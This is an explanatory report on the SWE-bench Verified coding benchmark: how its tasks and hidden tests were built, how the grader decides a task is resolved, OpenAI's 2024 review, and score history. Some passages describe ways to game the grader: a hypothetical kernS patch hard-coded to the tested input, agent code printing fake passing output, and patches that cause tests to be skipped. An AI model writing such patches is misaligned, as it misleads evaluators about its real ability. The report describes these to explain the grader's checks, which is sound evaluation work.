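# SWE-bench Verified: how it grades AI agents that repair code, and what its scores show

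## From a GitHub issue to a benchmark task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that researchers and AI companies use to measure how well AI systems repair existing software. Each task began as a real bug report or feature request in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The AI system has to change the project's code to fix the bug or add the feature, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the system never sees. Its score, the resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks it gets right.

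The 500 tasks come from a larger set of 2,294, called SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues describe how they built that set in *SWE-bench* (2023), and the tests that grade a task today still come from their procedure. A year later, OpenAI had professional programmers screen the tasks for fairness and, together with the original authors, released 500 that passed (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

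### Repositories, issues and patches

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. The record lets anyone restore the files to their state after any commit. All twelve projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code.

When a user finds a bug or wants a new feature, they can open an issue, which is a message with a title and a description. Someone with a solution then submits a pull request, a proposal to add commits to the project. The project's maintainers read it and may ask for changes. If they accept it, they merge it, which makes the new code part of the project.

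A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove from a program's files, which to add, and where. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs some part of the program on a known input and checks the result. Projects usually keep their tests in the same repository as the code, and a careful programmer who fixes a bug adds a test that would have caught it.

One of the tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The developers changed the code to check the setting and, if it was on, format the section like the ordinary list of parameters. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for such work, found the right function to edit, but its patch made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. The patch therefore failed a test that runs Sphinx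 with the setting off.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to open files or run tests. The scaffold is a program around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Together, the model and scaffold make an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the "harness", another common word for the scaffold.

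The simplest scaffolds are loops. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, describes one on its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes a single action, such as searching the code for a word. The scaffold runs the command inside a container, an isolated environment on the computer, and returns the output. The model then takes its next action, and the loop continues until it submits its work or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Its patch consists of all the changes it has made to the repository by then.

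### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected the tasks from existing pull requests rather than writing their own. They chose twelve popular projects with suitable licences from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023, then gathered all 93,139 of the projects' pull requests. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have more tests.

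The first filter kept only merged pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed at least one test file. A script checked for resolved issues by searching the title, description and commit messages for phrases like "fixes #24". Any file with a word like "test" in its path counted as a test file. The filter left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight pull requests.

The authors then split each of these pull requests into two parts. Changes to files with a testing-related word in their path became the test patch, and the remaining changes, which contained the actual repair, became the gold patch. This split made it possible to give an AI system the problem while withholding the developers' repair and tests.

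The second filter involved running the code. Old software often needs old versions of other software, so the authors set up a working environment by hand for each release version of each project. Then, for every candidate, a script went through these steps:

1. Return the repository to the commit on which the pull request was based, and install it.
2. Apply the test patch.
3. Run all tests in the files that the test patch touches, and save the results as the first log.
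4. Apply the gold patch.
5. Run the same tests again, and save the second log.

A candidate was dropped if any step failed, which eliminated roughly half of them. Candidates were also dropped if their first log contained errors of the kind that arise when a test calls a function that does not exist yet. To pass such a test, the solver would have to guess the name the developers chose for their new function, which is close to impossible for a person or a machine. Finally, at least one test had to fail in the first log and pass in the second. These filters left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the pull requests.

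The two logs also determine the lists of tests used to grade every later attempt. Each test can pass or fail both before and after the gold patch, which gives four combinations. Tests that fail before and pass after go on the FAIL_TO_PASS list, and tests that pass both times go on PASS_TO_PASS. The SWE-bench team also recorded the other two combinations, but they don't affect grading. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes with the agent's patch applied.

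The test patch is already there during both runs, so only the gold patch differs between them. No one has to judge which tests belong to the bug, because they are identified by whether the developers' fix changes their results. For grading purposes, the "bug" is therefore whatever that fix changed in the test results, and no step checks whether the issue text asks for the same thing. If the developers also fixed a second problem and tested for it, that test is on the list too, and an agent that did exactly what the issue requested will fail.

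The PASS_TO_PASS list covers only part of the project, because the script runs only the test files that the test patch touches. An agent's patch can break something elsewhere in the project without failing any graded test.

### How large the tasks are, and where they come from

The typical task requires a small change to a large codebase. In the original set, the median issue text has 140 words, and the median repository has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. A typical task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test, which checks the repair, and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, which check that existing behaviour still works.

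A few very large tasks raise the averages. The mean gold patch changes 33 lines, and the mean number of FAIL_TO_PASS tests is 9.1, with a maximum of 1,633. But only 40% of tasks have two or more FAIL_TO_PASS tests, so for most tasks a single test checks whether the agent fixed the bug.

The projects contribute very unequally, as the counts from Jimenez and colleagues show.

| Project | What it is for | Pull requests | After first filter | Final tasks |
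|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | building websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | symbolic algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | plotting | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | running tests | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
| xarray | labelled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
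| Pylint | checking code for errors | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| Requests | fetching data from the web | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| Flask | small web applications | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |

Django and Matplotlib started with almost the same number of pull requests, but the filters left Django with more than four times as many tasks. About 17% of Django's pull requests passed the first filter, against 6% of Matplotlib's, and Django's candidates also made it through the test runs more often. The mix of tasks therefore probably reflects whether contributors name the issue they fix, whether they add a test, and whether old versions still install, more than it reflects where Python programmers run into trouble.

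Django supplied 37% of the original tasks, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) puts its share of the 500 Verified tasks at nearly half. The five largest projects make up over 80% of the 500, and the five smallest only about 8%. Knowing Django well therefore gives a model an advantage on this benchmark, while weakness in Flask barely lowers its score. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the 500 tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests.

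### What the agent gets

The agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the title and body of each issue the pull request resolved. Jimenez and colleagues also saved comments written before the pull request's first commit, since these often hint at a solution, but stored them in a separate field and did not use them in their experiments.

The agent does not see the gold patch, the test patch, the two lists of tests or the discussion under the pull request, where developers often settle what the fix should do. The project's older tests are still in the repository, and the agent can run them if its scaffold lets it run code, but it cannot know which of them will count toward its grade.

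Brand and Denain compare this to what a maintainer of the project would see. The comparison is fair for the files, but a maintainer who finds an issue unclear can ask the user what they meant, while the agent has to guess.

### The record of top scores

In the first experiments, which didn't use agents, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model a single prompt containing the issue and some of the project's files, and asked for a patch in reply. They chose the files with BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 45 of the 2,294 original tasks (1.96%).

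Poor search results partly explain the low score. At the prompt length that gave this score, BM25 found at least one of the files that needed editing in only about 35% of tasks. But Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of tasks when given exactly the files that the gold patch edits. Many of its patches were too badly formed to be applied.

Scaffolds quickly raised scores. According to SWE-bench's news list, its team announced 12.47% on the original set in March 2024 with SWE-agent, a scaffold with its own tools for searching and editing files. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set of 500 using a scaffold called Agentless. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original set, so the change of tasks accounts for a doubling. The rise from 1.96% to 33.2% therefore reflects changes in the scaffold and the tasks as well as any progress in models.

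The scores in the rest of this report cover all or nearly all of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Companies sometimes left out tasks that would not run on their machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic tested later models on the full set.

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reached 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November and still led the list in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. The companies reported these three scores themselves, and the list doesn't name the scaffolds. When Vals AI ran Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, it scored 76.4% (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

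The remaining gap closed within months. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) drew from the company's documents, which again did not name a scaffold. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0%, averaged over five attempts, also without naming the scaffold. Vals AI's list of 1 September 2026 has the same model at 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks, in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 follows at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both in mini-SWE-agent. The two results for Opus 5 differ by 1.0 point, while first and third place on that list differ by 0.8, so the order at the top means very little.

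These may be the last top scores of interest. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because results have saturated, and no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI has also stopped using it, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results for three related benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal) but not for Verified.

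## One SymPy bug through the official grader

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. It can simplify or solve an expression like 2*x/(x-1) without knowing the value of x. Many users enter expressions as text, which a function called sympify converts into a form SymPy can work with. Sympify sometimes simplifies along the way, so the result may look nothing like what the user typed. The documentation on SymPy Gamma, a website for using SymPy in a browser, suggests another function, kernS, for people who want to keep the structure. Its example is an expression that normally simplifies to -1 but doesn't with kernS.

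A user found that SymPy's kernS function crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". They opened an issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment", with a few lines of code that reproduce the crash. The error means that Python tried to read the variable kern before it had a value. The developers fixed the function and added one line to its test, test_kernS, which requires kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") to equal 2*x/(x-1).

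OpenAI published this task as an example of a good one when it released SWE-bench Verified. Annotators gave both the issue and the test the best possible rating, because the issue shows exactly what goes wrong and the test uses the same input. The task is therefore useful to follow through the grader, since any surprising verdict would come from the grading rules rather than an unclear issue.

### From the patch to the test output

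SWE-bench's *Harness API* is a documentation page that prints the grader's source code. By late 2026 the grader worked as follows.

For each task, the grader receives the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. It starts a new container from a stored image, which holds the repository as it stood before the fix and the old software that this version needs. The agent's own container isn't used, so the tests run without any extra packages the agent installed there.

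The original grader ran on the user's own machine, without containers. Jimenez and colleagues describe how it restored the right commit, activated an environment for that release and installed the project. OpenAI found that these environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably, so tests could fail regardless of the patch. It developed the container version with Jimenez and colleagues in 2024.

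Next, the grader applies the patch. A patch locates each edit partly by the unchanged lines around it, and a model that writes a patch by hand can easily miscopy those lines or miscount them. The grader is therefore lenient. It tries four commands in turn:

1. The ordinary `git apply`, which needs an exact match.
2. A version that tries to merge the change if it doesn't fit exactly.
3. A version that applies the parts that fit, though the attempt still counts as failed if any part does not.
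4. The older Unix program `patch`, which may ignore up to five of the surrounding lines.

A failed attempt can leave files half edited, so the grader restores the repository before each new attempt. If all four commands report failure, it checks whether the complete change is in place anyway. If it isn't, grading stops and the task counts as unresolved.

The original grader tried to repair a bad patch instead, by removing surplus surrounding lines and recalculating the line numbers. In the main 2023 experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, 302 of the 988 Claude 2 patches that applied needed this repair. It should matter much less for today's agents, which edit the files directly and use git to write the patch. How lenient the grader is with untidy patches also depends on where it runs. A version for Modal, a cloud computing service, tries only two commands to apply a patch, so an untidy patch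 could apply on a researcher's own machine and fail on Modal.

The grader then runs the evaluation script, a short list of shell commands stored with the task. The script puts the hidden tests in place and prints a marker. It then runs the project's test program on the test files that the developers changed, prints a second marker, and returns the test files to their earlier state. The grader now adds the hidden tests after the agent's patch, but the 2023 version added them before it.

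The script runs once per patch, so a test that sometimes fails at random can make the grader reject a correct patch. If the tests are still running when the script's time limit expires, the grader stops them and counts the task as unresolved.

Users can check the whole set-up with two control runs of the grader, one with the gold patches, which should resolve every task, and one with no patches, which should resolve none.

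### Turning the output into test results

Each project's test program prints its results as text for people to read, in its own format. The grader uses a parser, a small function written for that format, to extract each test's status (such as PASSED or FAILED) from the text between the two markers.

SymPy's parser, one of the simplest, looks for lines that start with "test_" and takes the first word as the test's name. It reads the status from the end of the line, where "ok" means PASSED, "F" means FAILED and "E" means ERROR. Without a fix, kernS crashes during its test, and the line ends in "E". With the gold patch, the line reads "test_kernS ok", and the parser records a pass.

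This parser records each test's name but not its file, so if two files contain tests with the same name, the later result replaces the earlier one. It also has no rule for tests that SymPy skips or expects to fail, so it records no status for them.

Most of the other projects use pytest, whose output puts a word like PASSED next to the name of each test. Django has its own test program, which produces output that is much harder to read. It normally prints a passing test's name, three dots and "ok" on one line, but other messages can land in the middle and push the "ok" onto a later line. The parser has special patterns for three known interruptions and an exception for one task. A comment above the patterns reads "This is very brittle, we should do better". Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django, and their verdicts all depend on this parser.

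This is probably less serious than it sounds, because Jimenez and colleagues used the same kind of parser to compile the lists of tests, so a test whose result the parser could never read would not have been listed. Errors occur when an agent's patch changes what the program prints and the parser misses a result that it found in the developers' run. A missed result counts as a failure, so these errors mostly lower scores.

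### The formula and its exceptions

Once every test has a status, the grader compares the results with the task's two lists. Write F for the FAIL_TO_PASS list, P for the PASS_TO_PASS list, and s(t) for the result of test t with the agent's patch applied. The verdict is:

resolved = 1 if and only if s(t) = pass for every test t in F ∪ P

Otherwise resolved = 0. The symbol ∪ means "union", so F ∪ P contains every test that is on either list.

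The formula depends on what counts as a pass, and this differs slightly between the lists.

| Result in the log | On FAIL_TO_PASS | On PASS_TO_PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | pass | pass |
| Expected failure | pass | pass |
| Skipped | fail | pass |
| Failed | fail | fail |
| Error | fail | fail |
| Missing from the log | fail | fail |

An expected failure is a test that the developers have marked as known to fail, so the grader accepts it when it fails. A skipped test is one that the test program leaves out, perhaps because it needs a different operating system. A skipped test in PASS_TO_PASS gives no sign that the patch broke anything, but one in FAIL_TO_PASS can't count as a pass, because a test that never ran is no evidence of a repair.

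In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues used a simpler rule that counted a test as a failure if it was missing or had any status other than a pass. SymPy tasks are still graded almost this way, because SymPy's parser records no status for skipped tests or expected failures. These tests are therefore missing from the results and count as failures on either list.

The code works with the share of tests that pass on each list. In simplified form, it does this:

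```
f = share of FAIL_TO_PASS tests that pass   (1 if the list is empty)
p = share of PASS_TO_PASS tests that pass   (1 if the list is empty)

if f = 1 and p = 1:            FULL
if 0 < f < 1 and p = 1:        PARTIAL
in all other cases:            NO
```

The grader therefore counts an empty test list as passed. Only the PASS_TO_PASS list can be empty, since every task has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test. When that list is empty, the grader doesn't check whether a patch broke existing features.

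The grader counts a task as resolved only if the patch is rated FULL. A PARTIAL rating counts as unresolved, just like NO. An agent that passed 1,632 of the 1,633 FAIL_TO_PASS tests on the largest of the original tasks would get the same score for that task as an agent that submitted nothing.

Tasks that never reach this comparison still count in the total, so they lower the agent's score as much as a wrong answer does. The final report has separate counts for empty patches, tasks with no submission, and runs that ended in an error, such as a timeout or a patch that would not apply. If a user selects only certain tasks to grade, the report's total includes only those tasks.

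### Four patches for kernS

Four hypothetical patches illustrate these rules. The first is correct. With it, kernS never reads the variable before setting it and returns the right expression for any valid text.

The second contains the same repair, but its author also tidied up some code that sympify uses. Suppose that this change makes sympify mishandle fractions, and that a test on the PASS_TO_PASS list fails as a result.

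The third stops the crash without producing the answer. When the error occurs, kernS catches it and returns None, Python's value for "nothing".

The fourth adds a special case at the top of the function. If the text is exactly "(2*x)/(x-1)", kernS returns the correct expression. For all other text it runs the old code, so "(3*x)/(x-1)" still causes the crash.

| Imagined patch | test_kernS | PASS_TO_PASS tests | Resolved |
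|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | passes | all pass | 1 |
| Correct repair, but sympify breaks | passes | one fails | 0 |
| No crash, but no answer | fails | all pass | 0 |
| Works only for the tested input | passes | all pass | 1 |

The grader is right about the first three. The second patch fixes the issue itself, and only the PASS_TO_PASS list reveals the damage.

The third patch stops the crash, but the grader records no progress. The new line in test_kernS compares None with 2*x/(x-1) and fails, which makes the whole test fail. A patch that fixed the reported crash but broke something an older line in test_kernS checks would get the same verdict, and the log would again show one failed FAIL_TO_PASS test. PARTIAL is impossible here because test_kernS is the only FAIL_TO_PASS test. Most of the original tasks also have only one, so the grader could rarely recognise partial success even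 if it rewarded it.

The fourth patch is a false pass. Writing it requires no knowledge of the hidden test, since the issue contains the same input. test_kernS still deserves its perfect rating, because the annotators had to judge whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and any correct repair will pass it. But the test is a single line with a single input, so it can't rule out many incorrect repairs. Other researchers have since measured how often agents' patches pass wrongly and how often the tests reject correct ones.

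### Six kinds of outcome

The verdict groups very different failures together. To separate them, Jimenez and colleagues sorted the patches that applied into six classes by how many tests on each list passed. The counts below come from the experiment in which they gave the models exactly the files the gold patch edits.

| Class | FAIL_TO_PASS tests passed | PASS_TO_PASS tests passed | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b |
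|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | all | all | 110 | 91 |
| Breaking Resolved | all | not all | 26 | 10 |
| Partially Resolved | some | all | 15 | 10 |
| Work in Progress | some | not all | 20 | 16 |
| No-Op | none | all | 471 | 672 |
| Regression | none | not all | 436 | 397 |
| Total | | | 1,078 | 1,196 |

The correct kernS patch and the one with the special case are both Resolved. The patch that damages sympify is Breaking Resolved, and the one that returns None is a No-Op. That last name is slightly misleading. Programmers use "no-op" for an instruction that does nothing, but the class includes any patch that passes no FAIL_TO_PASS test and breaks no PASS_TO_PASS test, however much it changes.

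Most of the models' patches made no measurable progress on the issue. No-Ops and Regressions made up 84% of Claude 2's patches and 89% of SWE-Llama 13b's. Giving full credit to every Partially Resolved patch would have raised Claude 2's score in this experiment only from 4.8% to 5.4%.

The PASS_TO_PASS list mattered more. Claude 2 produced 136 patches that passed every FAIL_TO_PASS test, but 26 of them, about one in five, broke something else. So did 10 of the 101 such patches from SWE-Llama 13b. A grader that ran only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would have accepted all 36 of these faulty patches.

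Jimenez and colleagues read several of the patches in the three middle classes and found that the models had understood part of the task. Many patches failed because they fixed the immediate issue but didn't allow for other parts of the project that used the same code. The models saw only a few files and couldn't run any tests. Jimenez and colleagues suggested that models might do better if they could run the existing tests and keep editing, which is how agents now work. Such agents probably break fewer features, so the proportions in the table describe the models of 2023 and may not hold for current agents.

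### Checks against false success

A grader that runs an agent's code can make mistakes in the agent's favour. By late 2026 the SWE-bench team had added several checks against this, and comments in the grader's code explain what could go wrong without these checks.

The first concerns skipped tests. The grader now counts a skipped FAIL_TO_PASS test as failed. Without this rule, a skipped test would count as neither a success nor a failure. If a task's only FAIL_TO_PASS test was skipped, the grader would treat the list as empty and give it full marks, so a patch could resolve the task by causing that test to be skipped. The kernS task never had this weakness, because SymPy's parser doesn't record skipped tests and a missing test already counted as a failure.

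Another check deals with misleading output. The agent's code runs alongside the tests, so it can print text that looks like passing results, intentionally or not. But a test program also ends with an exit status, a number that shows whether it succeeded. The evaluation script now saves this number right after the tests finish. If it indicates a problem but the log shows no failing test, the grader rejects the run and marks the task unresolved. Passing this check doesn't prove that the printed results are true.

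The grader also rejects a run if it finds no test results and no other sign that the tests started. This check makes little difference for Python tasks, where missing tests count as failures anyway. But the same grader serves related benchmarks in other languages, and for six JavaScript projects it counts a missing test as a pass. Without this check, if the tests for one of those projects failed to start, the grader would count them all as passed.

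Older versions of the grader produced scores without these protections. Researchers who kept their logs can regrade them under the new rules without rerunning any tests. That would catch skipped tests, but older logs contain no exit status, so the grader still accepts the printed results.

The grader can also fail a correct patch. If the computer runs out of memory or loses its network connection, the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. The final report now labels such cases, using two groups of typical error messages found in the logs of unresolved tasks. Messages about memory, the network or a container that won't start suggest a fault in the environment. A timeout, a missing module or a run that found no tests is ambiguous, because the patch itself could be responsible. For example, an endless loop in the agent's code would also cause a timeout.

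The label is only advice to researchers, who can fix the fault and run the task again. Until they do, the task counts as unresolved and stays in the total. This is harsh on an agent that had bad luck, but dropping such tasks from the total would be worse, because a wrong patch that used up all the memory would then raise the agent's percentage.

### What the grader never examines

Because the grader runs only the test files that the developers changed, the second kernS patch might have counted as resolving the task if it had broken SymPy's code for integrals instead of sympify. In many of the models' failures in 2023, the patch broke other code that relied on the part it changed, which suggests that this gap is real. The tests caught those cases, but they can only catch damage that shows up in a file the grader runs.

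Code quality doesn't affect the grade either. In one scikit-learn task, a user got an error after passing true-or-false values to a model called HuberRegressor, which didn't convert them to numbers. The developers fixed this by using an option in one of the project's existing functions, while Claude 2 wrote a new function. Claude 2's patch resolved the task, but Jimenez and colleagues thought it was less efficient than the developers' fix and inconsistent with the rest of the code.

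Quality is also harder to measure than test results. In a task from Requests, the user had mistyped a proxy address and got a misleading error message. Claude 2 fixed this with 6 lines in one file, while the developers used 11 lines in two files. A maintainer might well prefer the longer patch, because Claude 2 added its new condition to an important and already complicated part of the program, raising the number of separate paths through that code from 3 to 5. The developers put theirs in a simpler function, where the number rose from 2 to 3, and created a new type of error for the problem. In an experiment reported in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' patches and could reject them for poor code quality as well as for faulty behaviour.

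The grader never receives the agent's trajectory, the record of the steps it took, so identical patches get the same verdict however they were produced. One agent may have found the cause of the kernS crash by reading the code carefully, another may have tried dozens of changes until one worked, and a third may have remembered the developers' fix from its training data.

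## The 2024 review that chose the 500 tasks

In early August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the original SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI, which used such scores to judge the risks of its own models, thought this figure understated what the agents could do. Some tasks looked hard or even impossible for reasons that had little to do with programming skill.

One of them comes from scikit-learn. A user noticed that TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns documents into numbers, accepts an option called copy but ignores it. In the issue, the user linked to two lines of code and asked whether they had missed something, but didn't say whether this was a bug or what should happen instead.

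An agent could reasonably make the option work or remove it. The developers instead kept the option without fixing it, and made the program warn anyone who used it that a later version would remove it. Their test passes only if the warning matches their exact wording, including the version numbers. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees.

This task has both an unclear issue and a test that is too specific. OpenAI's third complaint was that the test environments were unreliable, which the container version of the grader was meant to fix. All three problems can lower scores by causing false fails, where the grader rejects a patch that fixes the issue as described.

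### The annotators and their instructions

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to check a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for the annotators. Three annotators then independently rated each task. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per rating.

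OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked annotators to start with the issue text alone, without following its links or reading the discussion below it. They had to imagine an experienced engineer who could see the whole codebase but couldn't ask anyone a question. After rating the issue, they studied the gold patch and the test patch, then rated the tests. They had to explain each rating in writing, using at least 100 characters.

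| Label | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, but unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and unclear what a solution would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

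The instructions use the scikit-learn task as an example of label 2 for the issue and label 3 for the tests.

Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major fault. OpenAI accepted labels 0 and 1 and treated 2 and 3 as reasons to discard the task. Where the three annotators disagreed, the highest label counted. Write qᵢ for annotator i's label for the issue, tᵢ for the label for the tests, and oᵢ = 1 if the annotator reported another major fault (otherwise 0). The rule is then:

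kept = 1 if and only if qᵢ ≤ 1, tᵢ ≤ 1 and oᵢ = 0 for i = 1, 2 and 3

One annotator's objection was therefore enough to remove a task. If three annotators each noticed a real fault 70% of the time and wrongly objected to a sound task 20% of the time, independently, a faulty task would have a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of surviving, but a sound one would have a 48.8% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being removed. OpenAI knew that its rule would remove good tasks, and accepted this to have more confidence in the ones that remained.

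### Two thirds of the tasks removed

The annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review removed 68.3% of the sample for these or other major faults.

The first two figures add up to 99.4%, but the review removed only 68.3% of tasks. At least 31.1% of all tasks therefore had both an unclear issue and unfair tests, which is about four in five of those with unclear issues. This overlap makes sense because a test written for one interpretation of a vague request can reject solutions based on another.

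It is unclear how many of the removed tasks were faulty, because OpenAI's annotators often disagreed. Oliva and colleagues measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report an alpha of 0.21 in one place and 0.24 in another for whether to accept or reject the issue text, and 0.41 for the tests. The usual minimum for trusting such labels is about 0.67. The 68.3% is therefore best read as the share of tasks that at least one of three annotators objected to, and a majority vote would have removed fewer.

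OpenAI's annotators may not have been unusually careless. Oliva and colleagues applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from another dataset, with seven software engineering researchers who met weekly to discuss their disagreements. After about 882 hours of work, their agreement had never reached 0.67 either. They agreed better on the tests in one early week, which they attributed to a project they already knew, and worst in a week that included a project they knew poorly.

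Later reviews based on the rubric removed a far smaller share of tasks than the 68.3% removed in 2024. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of mobile app tasks, excluded 24.8% of 541 candidates, and *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers other programming languages, excluded about a third of 2,456. These tasks come from other projects, so the comparison can't show that the 2024 review was too harsh, but it does show that the 68.3% figure can't be used to estimate how many GitHub issues in general make bad tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) used three language models to judge whether the issues were clear, and any one of them could still veto a task.

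### How OpenAI drew the final 500

About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the review. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random from the shorter ones. This last step removed only about 39 tasks, compared with about 1,160 removed by the review.

*SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, reports that each task's final time estimate was the majority choice of its three annotators, or the middle one if all three differed, rather than the highest. The table combines percentages from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) with Vals AI's counts for the released set.

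| Estimated time for the fix | Share of the 1,699 | Share of the 500 | Tasks in the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 194 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 261 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3 |

OpenAI puts 196 tasks in its easy subset (under 15 minutes) and 45 in its hard subset (over an hour). Vals AI counts 194 tasks under 15 minutes.

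Although OpenAI favoured long tasks in the draw, their share fell from 22.2% of the sample to 9% of the final set. Only 45 of about 377 long tasks remained, so the review rejected roughly 88% of them, compared with about 63% of the short ones. A larger change probably involves more decisions that the issue text leaves open, and each is another point where a test could require something the agent couldn't know.

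The time labels are rough, and they assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed engineers on four of the tasks labelled under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours took between 2 and 3 hours each. Six tasks are too few to correct the labels, but they suggest that "under 15 minutes" is too low for someone new to the project.

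The labels work better as a ranking. Brand and Denain found that the gold patches change an average of 5 lines in the easiest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour group. Models also resolve fewer of the longer tasks. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5 resolved 84% of the easiest group, 65% of the next and 26% of the 1-to-4-hour group. The differences are much smaller for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 resolved 98%, 97% and 90%.

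### Fairer tasks or easier ones?

With Agentless, the best of several scaffolds that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed Agentless to follow a fixed sequence of finding the relevant code, repairing it and checking the result. OpenAI attributed the higher score mainly to removing impossible tasks. But the new set also has a larger share of easy tasks, which would raise the score even if every removed task had been fair.

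This second explanation can account for only part of the 17-point rise. In the table above, only the easiest group gained in share, from 24.5% to 38.8%, or by a factor of 1.58. The change in difficulty would help most if GPT-4o had resolved nothing outside that group, in which case its score would have risen from 16% to 25.3%. That still leaves about 8 points unexplained. In a more realistic case, GPT-4o might have resolved 30% of the easiest group, 14% of the next, 6% of the third and none of the longest tasks, which gives 16% on the original set but only about 19.5% on the new one. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, but a gap of even 8 points on 500 tasks is unlikely to be luck.

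OpenAI also checked this by comparing resolve rates within each difficulty group, averaged over the scaffolds. If the new set merely contained more easy tasks, these rates would have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset designed to be easier. Instead, the rates rose on the new set, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which contain most of the tasks.

So the new set is easier in some way that the time estimates don't capture. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't show that the removed tasks were impossible. When an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the instructions let annotators estimate the time as if someone had clarified it, so a vague issue with a three-line fix could count as easy. Removing vague tasks that a good engineer might still have worked out would also raise the rates within each group.

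GPT-4o's two scores suggest that some of the rejected tasks were solvable. If the 500 are typical of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review, tasks of that kind account for about 10.5 of the 16 points GPT-4o scored on the original set. The other 5.5 points must then come from tasks that the review would have rejected, which means GPT-4o resolved about 8% of those. Some of these successes may be incorrect patches that passed weak tests. Still, 8% is only a quarter of its rate on the accepted tasks, so the review mostly removed tasks that a capable agent was likely to fail.

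### What "verified" did not establish

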